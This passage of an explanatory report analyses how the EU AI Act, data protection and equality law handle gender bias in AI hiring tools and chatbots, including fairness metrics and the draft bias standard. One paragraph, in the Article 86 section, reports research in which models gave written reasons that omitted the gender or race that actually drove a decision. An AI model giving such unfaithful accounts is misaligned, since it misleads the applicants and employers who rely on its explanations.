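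The extension is only a permission, and Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias. The software firm must do so under Article 10, but the haulage company has no equivalent duty. An employer that would rather not know how the tool treats Black women can avoid collecting the data, though it would still be liable if the tool led it to discriminate. National equality law may require more. For example, the Dutch human rights institute found that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm.

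In March 2026, the European Parliament's research service summarised the positions on the Commission's proposal. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of solving practical problems with the Act, but called for strict limits on this use of sensitive data. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the permission, while the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned that the permission would apply to all AI systems. A European doctors' committee wanted the lawmakers to restore the test of strict necessity, and they did so in the final text.

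EDRi and its partners still object that advanced AI tools make it easy to identify the people behind the codes. They also warn that authorities will find it harder to notice misuse by providers of systems that aren't high-risk, because those providers have few other duties under the Act. These objections are stronger for a system with little effect on people's lives than for a hiring tool, where the alternative may be to leave a serious bias undiscovered. Data protection authorities can investigate misuse in either case.

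### May the firm record applicants' sex?

The ordinary GDPR rules still apply to information about sex, so the firm or employer needs a legal basis for recording it. A provider of a high-risk system could rely on its duty to look for bias. The haulage company could claim a legitimate interest, but would have to weigh that interest against those of the applicants. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment, because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. The company must also tell applicants why it wants the information, collect no more than necessary and delete the information when it no longer needs it.

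In *Mousse* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a French railway company that required online customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" didn't need this information to sell a ticket and could use a neutral greeting. It also mentioned the risk of discrimination based on gender identity. Testing for bias is a much better reason to ask about gender than politeness, but an employer must also consider whether it could do without the information.

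One practical solution is to ask applicants their sex on an optional form that neither the recruiters nor the ranking tool can see. Guessing it from their first names avoids having to ask, but produces errors, and the guesses are still personal data.

### What must the employer do?

Article 26 requires the haulage company to follow the tool's instructions and monitor how it works. If the company controls the tool's input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any of the tool's automatic records that it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool poses a risk to fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

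The company must also choose somebody with the competence, training and authority to oversee the tool. The provider must design the tool so that this person can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard its output. Awareness and authority may not be enough, since people often followed biased advice in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. Oversight also won't help Anna if the manager reads only the top ten CVs and so never sees hers. Reading a random sample of low-ranked CVs would help, but the Act doesn't specifically require it.

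The July 2026 amendment weakened a related duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who worked with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The person overseeing a high-risk system must still be competent.

Before using the tool, the company must inform its workers' representatives and any workers the tool will affect. Anna isn't an employee, but a separate rule requires companies to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This could be one of the Act's most useful rules for applicants, although it doesn't entitle Anna to her score.

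### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has six parts:

- how the deployer will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
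- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The haulage company doesn't have to do this. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, banks that score people's credit, and insurers that use AI to assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance. A city council or a private hospital would have to assess the CV tool, but a supermarket chain or carmaker would not, even if it received far more applications. A bank must assess its credit scoring system, but not its CV tool.

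The European Parliament wanted a broader duty for deployers in 2023, but the final compromise with governments limited it mainly to public services and those financial uses. Most people in the EU work for private employers, so the narrower duty leaves out much of the risk of sex discrimination at work. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring a data protection impact assessment when a company systematically profiles people and uses the profiles to make significant decisions about them. The haulage company will probably have to do one.

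A good data protection assessment would also consider discrimination, but in practice such assessments tend to focus on data security, as EDRi and its partners point out. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guide for researchers who apply for EU funding, presents a broader method. It rates the risk to each right separately, on a four-level scale from low to very high, and doesn't average the results (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Low risks to other rights therefore can't offset a high risk of sex discrimination. The guide is not official guidance on the Act, but a council could use the same method for a CV tool.

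The amended Act lets deployers refer to a data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in the fundamental rights assessment, which saves work where the two overlap. EDRi and its partners fear that some deployers will claim that the data protection assessment covers everything and skip the rest of the fundamental rights assessment.

The European Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the authority that supervises AI systems.

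The questionnaire follows the six parts of Article 27. Equality is relevant mainly to the parts about affected groups and risks of harm, but the article doesn't mention any particular group, such as women or men. If a hospital could enter "job applicants" as a single group, it could complete the assessment without considering whether the tool ranks women lower. A final version that is useful for gender equality would require deployers to consider women and men separately, as well as groups such as carers and older women.

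### What can a rejected applicant demand?

Article 86 gives Anna a right to an explanation from the haulage company if it based its decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her fundamental rights. Losing the chance of a job should qualify. The company then has to explain clearly what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were.

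Anna could use the explanation to start a discrimination claim. If the company replies that the tool marked her down for her career break, she can argue that this rule disadvantages women and ask the company to justify it. If the company says only that software helped its recruiters, she learns almost nothing, and a court may have to decide whether that explanation is "clear and meaningful". Article 86 gives her no right to other applicants' scores, which she might need to show that women generally rank lower.

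Even a detailed explanation can be wrong. Karvonen and Marks found that a model's written reasons may leave out the candidate's race or gender even when it changed the decision. An employer who simply passed on such reasons would mislead Anna without meaning to.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic behind decisions made solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say, as in most recruitment.

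Anna may lose this right if the transitional rule for older systems covers the tool. That rule exempts "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers, so an employer with an old CV tool would appear to be exempt from the duty to explain as well. An applicant would then have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

Under Article 85, Anna can also complain to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems much as similar authorities supervise unsafe products. Trade unions and campaign groups can complain too, even without an identified victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle Anna to a decision on her case or to compensation. To seek compensation, she would have to bring a claim under other law, such as national equality law.

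### What can the authorities do?

The market surveillance authority can demand the firm's documentation and order it to correct the tool or take it off the market. It can also act against a tool that meets the Act's requirements but poses a risk to fundamental rights. This safeguard matters because a firm could follow every procedure and still sell a tool that ranks women too low.

The amendment gives the AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms. If OpenAI sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise a small firm's tool built on OpenAI's model. The AI Office would also supervise Facebook's advertising algorithm. National authorities still supervise employers that only use these products.

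Equality bodies can obtain the documentation that companies must keep under the Act if they need it for their work. The original Article 77 let them request it directly from a company, but under the amended version they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. The European Parliament and Council stressed that equality bodies keep any power to question companies directly under other laws. EDRi and its partners expect the extra step to cause delays and weaken independent oversight. The effect will vary by country, since an equality body with strong powers of its own can still go directly to the company.

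Because documents may not show whether a tool discriminates, Article 77 also lets an equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. In Anna's case, the authority could submit pairs of CVs, one with a career break and one without, or one with a woman's name and one with a man's. Few applicants could run such a test themselves. The results could help an equality body persuade a court to shift the burden of proof.

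The maximum fine for breaking most of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A software firm with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000, while a large company with a turnover of €1 billion could face €30 million. The 2024 Act does not list the fundamental rights impact assessment among the duties that carry this maximum, so the penalty for skipping one depends on national rules. Fines go to the state rather than to people harmed by a tool.

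### Was the delay justified?

The Commission proposed the delay because standards and national authorities were not ready. Under its proposal, the high-risk rules would start once standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start date for those uses at December 2027, which gave companies 16 more months even if the standards were ready sooner.

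Business groups supported the delay, and some wanted a longer one. The European Parliament's research service reports that the telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, which represents small firms, argued that its members needed standards and practical guidance before the rules applied. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so there was no comparable official estimate of how much the delay would harm people whom biased systems reject.

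EDRi and its partners replied that the Commission should have solved the problem with timely guidance and better-funded authorities. They also argued that reopening the Act before its main duties had started would encourage companies to lobby against other digital laws. Their most concrete objection is that the delay rewards firms that launch before December 2027, because of the transitional rule for older systems.

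The case for the delay is weaker for hiring tools than for some other systems. Without harmonised standards, providers of biometric systems have to go to an outside assessment body, and such bodies were not ready either. The provider of a CV tool can assess its own product with or without a standard. Without one, it would still have been unsure how much bias testing was enough, and a small firm could have spent a lot of money on the wrong tests. But it could have compared results for women and men, and employers were already liable for sex discrimination.

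Lawmakers could have given companies more time without enlarging the exemption for older tools by setting a final deadline for private employers' systems, as they did for public authorities' systems. Standards bodies would still have had the same extra time, and companies would have gained much less by selling a CV tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

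## How is gender bias tested, and who decides what result is acceptable?

The AI Act will require the provider of a CV-ranking tool to look for bias and reduce it, but does not specify how much bias is too much. Testers usually measure bias in decisions with a fairness metric, a number that compares a system's results for women and men. A tool that passes on one metric can fail on another. Under the draft European standard on bias, the provider chooses the metric and the result it will accept.

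### Four fairness metrics

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs through the tool, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Among both men and women, the tool selects 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Unqualified | 40 | 60 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified but selected | 4 | 6 |
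| Selected in total | 52 | 38 |

Whether these results are fair depends on which shares we compare. In the next table, *S* means the tool selects a person, and *Q* means the person is qualified. P(*S* given *Q*) is the share of qualified people the tool selects. The tool meets a metric if its value is the same for women and men.

| Metric | What it compares | In symbols | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
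| Equal selection rates | Share of all applicants selected | P(*S*) | 52% | 38% |
| Equal true positive rates | Share of qualified applicants selected | P(*S* given *Q*) | 80% | 80% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unqualified applicants selected | P(*S* given not *Q*) | 10% | 10% |
| Equal precision | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | P(*Q* given *S*) | 92% | 84% |

Researchers call these metrics demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*).

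The provider could advertise the tool as fair because a qualified woman has the same chance of being selected as a qualified man. A women's organisation could reply that the tool selects only 38 women for every 52 men. The employer might complain that about 16 percent of the women it interviews turn out to be unqualified, compared with 8 percent of the men. Interviewers who notice this could start to think less of female candidates in general.

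### Why the metrics can't all be equal

Precision depends on three numbers: the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the share of applicants who are qualified, *p*. The qualified people whom the tool selects make up TPR·*p* of all applicants, and the unqualified ones make up FPR·(1 − *p*). Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both:

precision = TPR·*p* / (TPR·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*))

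For men this is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.04), or 92 percent. For women it is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or 84 percent. Dividing the top and bottom by TPR·*p* makes the cause easier to see:

precision = 1 / (1 + (FPR / TPR) · (1 − *p*) / *p*)

If the tool has the same TPR and FPR for both sexes, only the last fraction can differ. This is the number of unqualified applicants for each qualified one, 0.67 for men and 1.5 for women. The tool therefore has more chances to select an unqualified woman by mistake, and fewer qualified women to select. Precision can be equal only if *p* is the same for both sexes or the tool never selects an unqualified person.

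The selection rate has a similar formula:

selection rate = FPR + *p* · (TPR − FPR)

If error rates are equal but *p* differs between men and women, selection rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR. Such a tool would select qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. Precision would still differ, at 60 percent for men and 40 percent for women.

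A perfect tool would select all 60 qualified men and all 40 qualified women, meeting three of the four metrics but still having unequal selection rates. A tool that does better than a lottery, but wrongly selects some unqualified people of both sexes, can meet at most two. The same arithmetic applies to a human recruiter, so replacing the software with a person would not remove the conflict between the metrics.

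A provider can improve one metric at the expense of others. The tool could equalise the selection rates by selecting 14 more women. Even if it then selected all 40 qualified women, it would also select 12 unqualified women, so the false positive rate would be 20 percent for women and 10 percent for men. The tool could instead equalise precision by still selecting 32 qualified women but only two or three unqualified women, down from six. An unqualified man would then be more than twice as likely to get an interview as an unqualified woman.

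The conflict is much smaller when the groups are similar. If 52 of the men and 48 of the women were qualified, the same tool would select about 46 percent of the men and 44 percent of the women, with precision of 90 and 88 percent. A provider whose tool shows a large gap in selection rates should therefore check whether the applicants' qualifications differ enough to explain the gap before attributing it to the mathematics.

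### What if "qualified" is a biased judgement?

Three of the four metrics require the tester to know who is qualified. Testers often judge this from past assessments, which may be biased.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 women were qualified, but the managers who assessed them recognised only 40. The tester would still get the numbers in the tables and report a true positive rate of 80 percent for both sexes. Yet the managers called 60 women unqualified, and 20 of them were qualified. If the tool selected 10 percent of those 20, as it did with the rest of that group, it selected 2 of them. With the 32 it selected from the recognised 40, that makes 34 of the 60 qualified women, or 57 percent. The test would therefore miss a gap of 23 percentage points between men and women.

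The selection rate doesn't depend on the managers' judgements, so the gap between 52 and 38 percent would still be visible. But the same gap would appear if fewer women really were qualified. To tell bias from a real difference in qualifications, the tester needs separate evidence, such as a skills test that examiners mark without seeing names.

Records of later job performance only partly solve the problem. An employer has them only for people it hired, so it can estimate precision (the share of the tool's picks who were good) but not how many good applicants the tool rejected. The managers who write the performance ratings may also repeat the same prejudice.

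The researchers who rebuilt the Austrian employment service's model had data on whether every jobseeker found work. They could therefore take the women and men who did not find work and compare how often the model had put each sex in group A (the false positive rate). But whether somebody finds work also depends on employers, some of whom discriminate, so even this outcome is not a neutral measure of ability.

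A gap in false positive rates is a minor problem in some uses of a system and the most serious one in others. In the Austrian case, a false positive could deny a woman help she needed. In recruitment, it gets an unqualified applicant an interview, and in fraud detection, it puts an innocent person under investigation.

### Which metric fits the law?

EU sex discrimination law doesn't define equality by any of these metrics. Group averages can't prove or rule out direct discrimination, since a tool could reject some women and some men because of their sex and still have equal rejection rates overall. A name-swap test is closer to the legal question of whether someone was treated worse because of their sex.

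An applicant could cite the selection rates of 52 and 38 percent to show a disadvantage, the first step of an indirect discrimination claim. The employer could then use the equal true positive rates to argue that the tool selects people for their qualifications, a legitimate aim. That defence works only if the tool's definition of "qualified" reflects what the job requires. A tool that treats career breaks as a lack of qualification could have perfect true positive rates by its own definition and still discriminate.

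Equal true positive and false positive rates fit formal equality, the idea that the law should treat people in comparable situations alike. Equal selection rates are closer to substantive equality, which also takes results into account, because past discrimination may explain why fewer women have the required experience. Equal precision mainly reflects the employer's interest in reliable recommendations. It can help show that a tool is an appropriate way of choosing staff, but a court can learn little from it about the qualified women the tool rejected.

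The law also limits how a provider can equalise results for women and men. The easiest method is to set a lower pass mark for women, but a man who narrowly failed could then complain that a woman with his score would have passed. An automatic lower pass mark is unlikely to meet the conditions for positive action in *Marschall*. Changing what the tool measures is safer, for example by removing career breaks from the score.

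The EU has no general figure for how large a gap must be to suggest discrimination, and national courts judge this case by case. In the United States, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of discrimination. The women's rate in the example is 73 percent of the men's, so the tool would fail this test.

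### Why stereotype benchmarks predict harm poorly

A chatbot's story about a nurse involves no selection and has no correct answer, so these four metrics don't directly apply to it. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Many benchmarks, including one that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, measure how often a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in a pair, so the ideal score is 50 percent.

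Such a score can rank models in the wrong order, because it counts how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability but ignores how much higher. Suppose one model does this in 60 of 100 pairs, but the difference is always small. Another does it in 52 pairs, but the difference is so large in those about nurses and engineers that the model almost never writes about a male nurse or a female engineer. The second model gets the better score, although its users will see more stereotypes.

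Benchmark questions are also much simpler than real tasks. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, a company that ran only the simple test would have wrongly concluded that instructions against bias solved the problem. Models may also do well because the test questions were in their training data, as Pearman and colleagues suspected.

A single score can't measure both stereotyping and the harm of leaving women out. A model that avoids gender wherever possible will improve its score by producing fewer stereotyped sentences, but it may also omit women, as happened with female characters in the animal stories.

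Benchmarks are still useful for detecting a sudden rise in stereotyping after an update, which is a good reason to investigate. The European test also covered 30 languages at a cost that few studies of real users could match. But a low stereotyping score is weak evidence that a particular product is safe.

A better test starts with what people use the system for. If a tool summarises CVs, researchers can give recruiters its summaries of identical applications by women and men. The recruiters then decide whom to invite, so the researchers can compare selection rates again. This costs more than running a benchmark, and the results apply only to similar jobs and recruiters. But it would measure whether people act differently because of a biased summary, which Rickman's study of care records left open.

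### How a standard gains legal effect

Companies will look for practical guidance on these choices in a harmonised standard. The European Commission described how such standards are developed in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first asks European standards bodies to write them. For the AI Act, it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, which then go out for public comment.

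The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates the presumption of compliance only after this publication. The European Parliament and national governments can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

The presumption applies to the AI Act, not to discrimination law. If a CV tool meets the standard but leads an employer to reject Anna because she is a woman, she can still sue.

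EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft attracted 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support in a consultation that ended in January 2026. The Official Journal published the standard's reference on 14 October.

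The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month. If the comment period ends in early 2027 and the remaining steps take as long as they did for EN 18286, the reference will appear in the autumn, shortly before the duties for hiring tools start in December. Providers would then have little time to adapt their tests, unless they worked from the draft.

### What the draft on bias requires

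According to Napolitano, the draft sets out a sequence of decisions for the provider, which must:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex;
- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
- set the tolerances, meaning how large an error it will accept, before testing;
- record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

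The draft also includes a warning that a provider cannot optimise all the metrics at once. This is an advance on earlier documents. CEN and CENELEC already had two documents on data quality and unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) found that these avoided the question of what bias is and how companies should mitigate it. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) does cover several fairness metrics, but technical reports have no legal effect under the Act.

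In the worked example, the provider might choose equal true positive rates with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The tool would pass, because its rate is 80 percent for each sex. If the provider chose equal selection rates with the same tolerance, the tool would fail, because it selects 52 percent of one sex and 38 percent of the other. Setting the tolerance in advance is only a partial safeguard, because a provider that has sold earlier versions of the tool will often know which metric the tool is likely to pass. Much therefore depends on how strictly authorities examine the provider's justification for its choice.

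Napolitano reports that the draft puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose test must show that the system is acceptable rather than presume it. This matters most with small samples. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 47 of 100 women, and the tolerance is 5 points. The measured gap is 3 points, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be from 11 points in favour of women to 17 points in favour of men, so the test doesn't show that the tool is within the tolerance.

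A conventional significance test would find no evidence of bias, and a careless tester would let the tool pass. If the provider has to show that the gap is within the tolerance, the tool fails until a larger test shows this. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men and the same selection rates as before, the plausible range for the gap would be 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points, and the tool would pass. Requiring this proof would keep providers from benefiting from tests too small to detect a gap.

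The draft requires the provider to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore show that its tool gives women and men similar scores without checking whether employers then interview them at similar rates. The draft may stop short of requiring that check partly because employers hold the data on whom they interviewed, but the required tests then leave out the stage at which applicants are turned down.

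According to ETUC, the draft also covers only bias that the provider or deployer does not intend, whether it comes from data or from the design of the algorithm. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, refers to bias that is unwanted "according to their specification of the AI system". Software designed to exclude women would seem to fall outside this, although discrimination law already forbids employers to use it that way. It is less clear whether the draft covers a tool that deliberately marks down career breaks, because the provider intends the rule but not the disadvantage to women, and could argue that the rule is part of the specification.

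### Should the provider choose?

The strongest practical reason for leaving the choice to providers is that AI systems have different uses. A system that looks for breast cancer should flag far more women than men, so requiring equal selection rates would make it useless. In fraud detection, the rate of false accusations may matter most. Davis and Schmidt point out that bias depends heavily on context, and that a standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values.

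This is a good argument for using different metrics for different uses, but a much weaker one for letting two firms that sell competing CV tools choose different metrics. If one firm reports true positive rates and the other selection rates, an employer can't tell which tool treats women better. The standards bodies could require providers to report all four metrics for every hiring tool, and still let them explain which one they tried to equalise.

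Davis and Schmidt write that the AI Act in effect outsources difficult value questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. If the standard prescribed one metric, a private committee would decide what equality between women and men means in recruitment. If it prescribes none, the decision falls to a company with a commercial interest in passing the test. The draft standard on risk management takes a similar approach to the one on bias. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*.

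Letting providers choose freely may also be hard to reconcile with the Commission's criteria for approving standards. These include clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that make compliance objectively verifiable. A choice isn't arbitrary if the provider has to give good reasons for it, so the draft could still meet the criteria. But two providers could give equally good reasons for opposite choices. The Commission has not yet made its final assessment.

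Napolitano's main objection is that the people affected never see the choice. Providers share the bias profile only with the authorities. Applicants have some rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which idea of fairness the provider adopted, what biases it found or how much bias it would tolerate. An applicant may lose an interview because of a badly chosen threshold that nobody outside the company examines. The Facebook case came to light only because Global Witness investigated.

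An equality body can obtain the profile through the market surveillance authority, but somebody must first suspect a problem. Providers may fear that publishing full test results would reveal trade secrets or help applicants manipulate the system. That is a reason to keep the detailed scoring rules confidential, but hardly a reason to withhold the name of the metric, the tolerance and the results for women and men.

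### Who writes the standard?

The work on the standard itself has also been largely closed to the public. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and publish minutes and working documents.

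The Commission replied that it did not have this information. Its staff attend JTC 21 meetings as observers, but the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part. The Commission added that it would have to refuse public access to the preparatory documents anyway, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In its view, drafts are not yet part of EU law, and anyone can comment on them during the public consultation.

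It also considered industry's central role reasonable, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. In any case, it argued, a 2025 survey had found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But according to ETUC, only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and the results may not be representative. More than half of 146 could be as few as 74 people, or 38 percent of all 195, so industry and consultancies could still be in the majority if most of those who didn't answer work for them.

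Seats on a committee also don't guarantee equal influence. Large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years. ETUC receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, not just AI, and the consumer organisation ANEC receives €1.37 million. The Commission acknowledged that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to take part.

Equality bodies take part through their European network, Equinet, which the Commission named among the organisations active in the work. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for equality bodies, includes a section on whether standards will decide when AI is too biased.

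In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In an April 2026 letter on the complaint, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether this also applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She considered the issue significant because the standards can affect fundamental rights.

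Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of the standards before approval, and efforts to involve civil society. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's office publicised this request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

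The Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. A women's organisation can comment on prEN 18283 while the consultation is open, but without the minutes it can't find out who argued for leaving the choice of metric to providers or what alternatives the committee rejected.

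## Which rules cover chatbots and image generators that are not high-risk?

No EU rule specifically requires providers of ordinary chatbots or image generators to check the stories and pictures these systems produce for gender stereotypes. Several laws apply to these systems, but they mostly deal with documentation, extreme risks, labelling or sexual abuse. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, comes closest to requiring such checks. ChatGPT must comply with the DSA's strictest duties by January 2027.

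Suppose a primary school teacher asks a chatbot for an illustrated story about a class visit to an engineering firm. In the story, the boys build a model bridge while the girls tidy up, and all the engineers in the pictures are men. The AI Act lists some uses of AI in education as high-risk, such as admissions and marking, but not writing stories for a class. The provider therefore has no duty under Article 10 to examine its data for bias. Article 4a allows the provider to use sensitive data for this purpose but doesn't require it to.

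### Documents about the model

The chatbot probably runs on a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 53, the model's provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show this documentation to the authorities on request. It must also tell firms that build products on the model about the model's capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or inform other firms, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

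Independent experts drafted the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how providers can meet these duties. One draft required providers to document any measures for detecting bias in their data, but not to share this information with firms that build on the model, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). This documentation requirement did not itself oblige providers to take such measures.

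The public summary is even less useful for finding stereotypes, because the AI Office's template mainly covers the types and sources of data, such as large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. The teacher might learn that the training data included Wikipedia, but not how few of Wikipedia's biographies are about women.

### How discrimination dropped off the mandatory list

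Article 55 adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on these duties, assumes that they will apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They would probably not cover a small company's image generator.

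A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as safety or fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. The experts changed their minds about whether discrimination fits this definition.

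| Version of the Code | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five risks that every signatory had to assess |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of optional risks |
| Final version, July 2025 | An example to consider, but not one of the four mandatory risks |

The first draft referred to large-scale illegal discrimination against "individuals, communities or societies", according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave examples, such as a model that passes on an illegal discriminatory pattern to many products, but excluded the lawful exercise of freedom of expression. So even when addressing discrimination was mandatory, the Code would not have covered the school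 story, which is legal. The later change to that requirement matters much more for hiring tools built on these models.

The experts justified the third draft by arguing that other parts of the AI Act, and other laws such as the DSA, dealt better with the risks whose assessment they had made optional. They also read the Act's definition of systemic risk to mean that such a risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities.

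The Center for Democracy & Technology replied that the Act's duties on bias mostly concern high-risk systems, so a biased model can end up in a product they don't cover. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. Campaign groups and academics added in an open letter, the Center's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the Act's negotiators had rejected the narrow reading. They also feared that the experts were under pressure to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign it.

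The experts' reading fits the words "specific to". GPT-2 XL wrote mostly about men in 2019, so gender bias is hardly specific to the most advanced models. The critics can point to the European test by Rowe and colleagues, in which stereotypes tended to grow with model size, though all the models were fairly small. They can also cite the Act's preamble, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination as risks of general-purpose models.

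The final Code partly meets the critics' demands. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code requires providers to consider four risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When a provider lists other risks its model could pose, it must draw on examples that include discrimination and intimate images made without consent. The provider then decides which of these other risks are systemic.

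For each mandatory risk, a provider must define measurable levels of danger and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. A provider that concludes discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model can skip this analysis for discrimination. Henkemeier and Goodger object in *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy* (2026) that nobody outside the provider reviews that conclusion until the AI Office reads the provider's report on the model.

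Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025, while Meta refused, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Unlike following a harmonised standard, signing the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

### A voluntary promise on gender equality

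Article 95, which expressly mentions gender equality, requires the AI Office and member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct. These codes are separate from the Code of Practice and can cover any AI system. A chatbot's provider could promise to follow some of the high-risk requirements, to assess and prevent harm to gender equality, or to make its development teams more diverse. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress.

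A good code could address the school story by committing a provider to generate a thousand stories about engineers in each language every year and publish the share of the engineers who are women. But no Article 95 code on gender equality appears to exist yet. A company that adopted one would have to pay for the tests and might get bad publicity from the results, while its competitors could keep quiet about theirs. The 2024 Act requires the Commission to evaluate, by August 2028, how well such codes work.

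### Labels for artificial content

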